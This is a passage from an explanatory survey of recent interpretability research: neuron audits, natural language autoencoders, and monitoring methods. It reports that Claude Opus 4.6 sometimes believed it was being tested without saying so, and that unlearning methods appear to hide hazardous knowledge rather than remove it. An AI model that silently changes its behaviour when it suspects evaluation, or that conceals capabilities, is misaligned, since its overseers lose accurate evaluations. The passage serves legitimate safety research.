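A complete account is very hard to produce even for an artificial network, where researchers can read every weight. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, released a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the largest network the group more or less fully understands has 32 weights, and that the group failed to reach the same understanding of one with 432 weights despite substantial effort.

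Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete account of a model's mechanisms. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that this has proven difficult, and that the team now gives priority to work that could help with safety within 18 months and to describing models at other levels of abstraction. Part of the reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output may reveal less about how they reached an answer. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

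Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method. One copy of a language model turns an activity pattern into a passage of text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the pattern from the text alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward text that is true of the model's computation. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, the texts suggested that the model sometimes believed it was in a test without saying so, and the researchers found support for this with other methods.

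Like a decoder's output, a text of this kind describes what the activity contains at one moment. It names neither neurons nor steps, and the model may not use the information it describes. It would not count as an explanation under 3M, but it could still be useful in a monitor, which only has to give correct warnings often enough.

Other researchers are going back to neurons. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field gave up on them too early. Cammarata's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B treats a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and finds one main job in roughly 90% of cases. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity one includes.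 Even if it is right, it covers only what each neuron responds to, and Kaplan and Craver also ask for an account of how the parts act on one another.

Neurons already have some practical uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons in open models by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than a keyword search. They steered the models about as well as trained methods did. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. These models scored lower on questions about it, but the neurons helped to show that most of the unlearning methods tested appear to hide the knowledge without removing it.
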